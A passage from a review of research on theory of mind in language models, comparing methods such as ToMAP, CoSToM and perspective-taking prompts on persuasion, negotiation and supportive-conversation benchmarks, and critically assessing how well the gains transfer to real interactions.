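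The persuader earns 0.33 for moving the partner's agreement from 0.25 to 0.50, and 1 for moving it from 0.75 to 1. If agreement falls, the persuader loses a similar proportion.

The table shows how far each persuader moved its partner, in percentage points, averaged over three collections of topics. Only the first partner took part in training.

| Persuader | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
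| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 8.4 | 5.4 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained without predictions | 14.7 | 12.9 | 16.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ToMAP | 19.2 | 11.3 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, untrained | 10.1 | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained without predictions | 19.0 | 17.7 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ToMAP | 23.8 | 18.9 | 30.4 |

Prompting the untrained Qwen persuader to think longer raised its score against the partner later used in training by less than a point, and ToMAP beat this plain chain of thought by about ten points. More than half of that advantage came from reinforcement learning without any predictions about the partner. Adding the predictions contributed another 4 or 5 points, but the results with new partners were mixed. Against Llama 3.1, the Qwen persuader did slightly worse with the predictions than without them. Against Phi-4, it scored only half a point higher than before any training.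 Part of what it learned seems specific to persuading the model it trained against.

There is decent evidence, though, that the predictions matter for that model. When Han and colleagues withheld them from the trained Qwen persuader, its score dropped from 19.2 to 14.5, about the level of the version trained without them. Replacing the predictions with the partner's actual ratings raised the score only to 19.4, so the classifier was accurate enough. Untrained models made little use of the same information. It lowered the small Qwen model's score slightly, left DeepSeek-R1's almost unchanged and raised GPT-4o's from 10.2 to 11.7. Training thus narrowed the familiar gap between having a belief and acting on it.

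There are two reasons to be cautious about ToMAP's gain. Its written reasoning grew longer during training than the other versions' did, so extra thinking may account for some of the gain. And a version trained with the three objections but no predicted attitudes scored 11.9, below the 14.7 of the version with neither. The objections may distract a persuader that doesn't know which ones matter, but the drop could also mean that results vary a lot between training runs. Training a persuader with random attitudes in place of the predicted ones would be a useful check.

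In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options and gives a probability for each, without writing any text. Including an estimate of someone's mental state in a prompt adds both a question ("What does Karl believe?") and an answer. They separated the two and found that the related questions accounted for most of the improvement in later judgements, while the predicted mental states helped only on some tasks. Some of the gains from MindDial and ToMA may therefore come from simply mentioning the partner's beliefs, rather than from the estimates themselves.

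None of these systems learns to ask about the other party's views when it needs to. ToMAP's partner argues back, which reveals its attitude, and Han and colleagues infer attitudes from the conversation because an opponent might not cooperate with questions. Nobody seems to have tried a trained persuader on MindGames, where the persuader has to question the rational target and a form that listed questions as moves helped o1-preview most.

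### From questions about minds to conversations

ToMA and ToMAP learn from how conversations turn out. An approach that needs fewer resources is to train a model on questions about mental states and hope that its conversations improve too. *CoSToM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026) does this by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

Their system uses two copies of one model. The first copy reads a negotiation, and the program passes that copy's activations from an early layer to the second copy, which answers a question such as how much each camper wants the firewood. Training adjusts only the first copy's early layers, to make the correct answer more likely. To write the next line of the negotiation, the second copy receives activations in the same way, but with an instruction to negotiate instead of the question. The system doesn't simulate or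 compare possible lines.

Li and colleagues chose early layers because the second copy answered best with activations from there. With Llama 3 8B, the copy got one camper's desires right 37 per cent of the time using the first layer and 2 per cent using a late one. They conclude that the model represents mental states mainly in its early layers. A simpler explanation is that early activations still carry most of the original wording, so the second copy can infer the answer from that. Sahin and colleagues found that the components that mattered for false beliefs were in the middle and later layers.

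Human experts rated the next reply at 100 moments in different negotiations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the ratings for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Reasoning about mental states | Negotiation strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.165 | 0.460 |
| MindDial's prompts | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| Training that also adjusts the second copy | 0.310 | 0.560 |
| CoSToM | 0.485 | 0.595 |

CoSToM made the replies look much more aware of the other camper's wishes, but it led only slightly on strategy. When GPT-5.1 rated the replies, the third method was slightly ahead on strategy. Li and colleagues didn't include plain chain of thought, and MindDial's prompts are the nearest substitute. Nobody responded to these replies, so the ratings can't show whether CoSToM would have negotiated a better deal. Some of the improvement also has little to do with subtle inference. In one persuasion example, the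 untrained model was playing Bob but addressed its reply to Bob.

*Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested more broadly whether such gains carry over. The researchers applied four techniques to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. In two of them, they prompted the model either to work out what the user is trying to achieve and may ask next (Foresee and Reflect) or to consider what the user knows and doesn't know (perspective-taking, adapted from SimToM). The other two were supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on synthetic stories about beliefs, which the researchers rewrote so that the main character was "I". They couldn't apply reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

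The models then took part in nine kinds of simulated interaction. In five, taken from the ChatBench benchmark, a user needed help with exam questions in physics, moral reasoning or one of three levels of mathematics. These were scored by how often the conversation led to the right answer. In two more, the user wanted code or an edited document. The code was scored by whether it passed its tests, and the document by how closely it matched a reference version. The last two were about mental health and emotional support, and were rated on seven qualities, including empathy, safety and ethics.

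The table shows how each technique changed the scores. The first two columns of numbers are in percentage points. The last two are changes in the average rating, which started at about 7.4. Changes of 0.06 or more in that rating are statistically significant.

| Model and technique | Hi-ToM, first person | ChatBench | Mental health | Emotional support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Foresee and Reflect | +5.3 | −0.4 | +0.02 | +0.05 |
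| Llama, perspective-taking | +4.0 | −1.5 | +0.12 | +0.08 |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | +4.6 | −1.8 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | not reported | −0.6 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o, Foresee and Reflect | +1.7 | +0.3 | +0.21 | +0.18 |
| GPT-4o, perspective-taking | +2.3 | −0.6 | +0.21 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o, supervised fine-tuning | +3.0 | +0.1 | +0.03 | +0.11 |

No technique significantly improved performance on any of the seven practical tasks. Supervised fine-tuning lowered Llama's physics score by 6.6 points, a significant drop, and its pass rate on code by about 4 points. GPT-4o improved by up to 4.3 points on moral reasoning, where one might expect theory of mind to help, but this could be chance.

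Most of the gains on static questions were small, so large benefits in conversation were unlikely. Reinforcement learning is the best test because it raised Llama's score on a first-person version of ToMi from 60.5 to 80.6 per cent. That improvement did not carry over to conversation, where the model's overall ratings stayed the same or fell slightly. Its ratings for ethics fell by 0.35 and 0.40, more than with any other technique.

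GPT-4o's better ratings in the supportive conversations came mainly from the two prompts. Theory of mind probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the Foresee and Reflect prompt also tells the model to "maintain a helpful, engaging, and supportive tone". A prompt that asked only for such a tone might have done as well, but Gong and colleagues didn't test one.

The study also provides little evidence about written reasoning, because both prompts describe an internal thought process but request only the reply. The perspective-taking prompt also includes an instruction not to show the thinking. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 have no hidden chain of thought, so they could not write down what the user knew before answering. Writing this down seems to be what helps most in the belief-writing methods. The results are therefore good evidence that training on stories transfers poorly to conversation,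 but weaker evidence against systems like MindDial, which write down their estimate of what the user knows before replying.

### Conversations with people

Few of these systems have been tested with human partners. For ToMAP, people only read 100 finished conversations and judged how far the persuaded model now agreed. Their judgments matched the model's own rating 78 per cent of the time, which shows that the ratings fit what the model wrote, but not that a person would have changed their mind. For ToMA, people checked the scoring model's reasons for its scores and found 93 per cent of those reasons valid.

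Qiu and colleagues had 16 students play with GPT-3.5, with and without MindDial's estimates. In the game about the shared friend, they succeeded 62.5 per cent of the time with the estimates and 57.1 per cent without. Those percentages match five games out of eight and four out of seven, which are too few to show whether the estimates helped them succeed. The students enjoyed that game more with the estimates, rating it 7.6 out of 10 against 5.3 without.

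In the larger study by Gong and colleagues, 100 people chose a personal topic, such as a job crisis or academic pressure, and talked about it for three rounds. In each round they ranked replies from the unmodified model and each modified version, without knowing which was which. With GPT-4o, perspective-taking had the best average rank, 2.43 out of 4, compared with 2.53 for the unmodified model. With Llama, perspective-taking averaged 2.88 out of 5 and the unmodified model 3.09. Neither set of rankings differed significantly from chance (p = 0.52 and p = 0.94), and people hardly agreed about which version was best.

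About 50 people ranked each family of models, so the study could have missed a small preference. The design also favours replies that people like immediately. After each round, the conversation continued from the reply the person had ranked first, so one version often had to follow on from another's reply. A version that asked a question in the first round to give better advice in the third could benefit only if the person ranked the question first.
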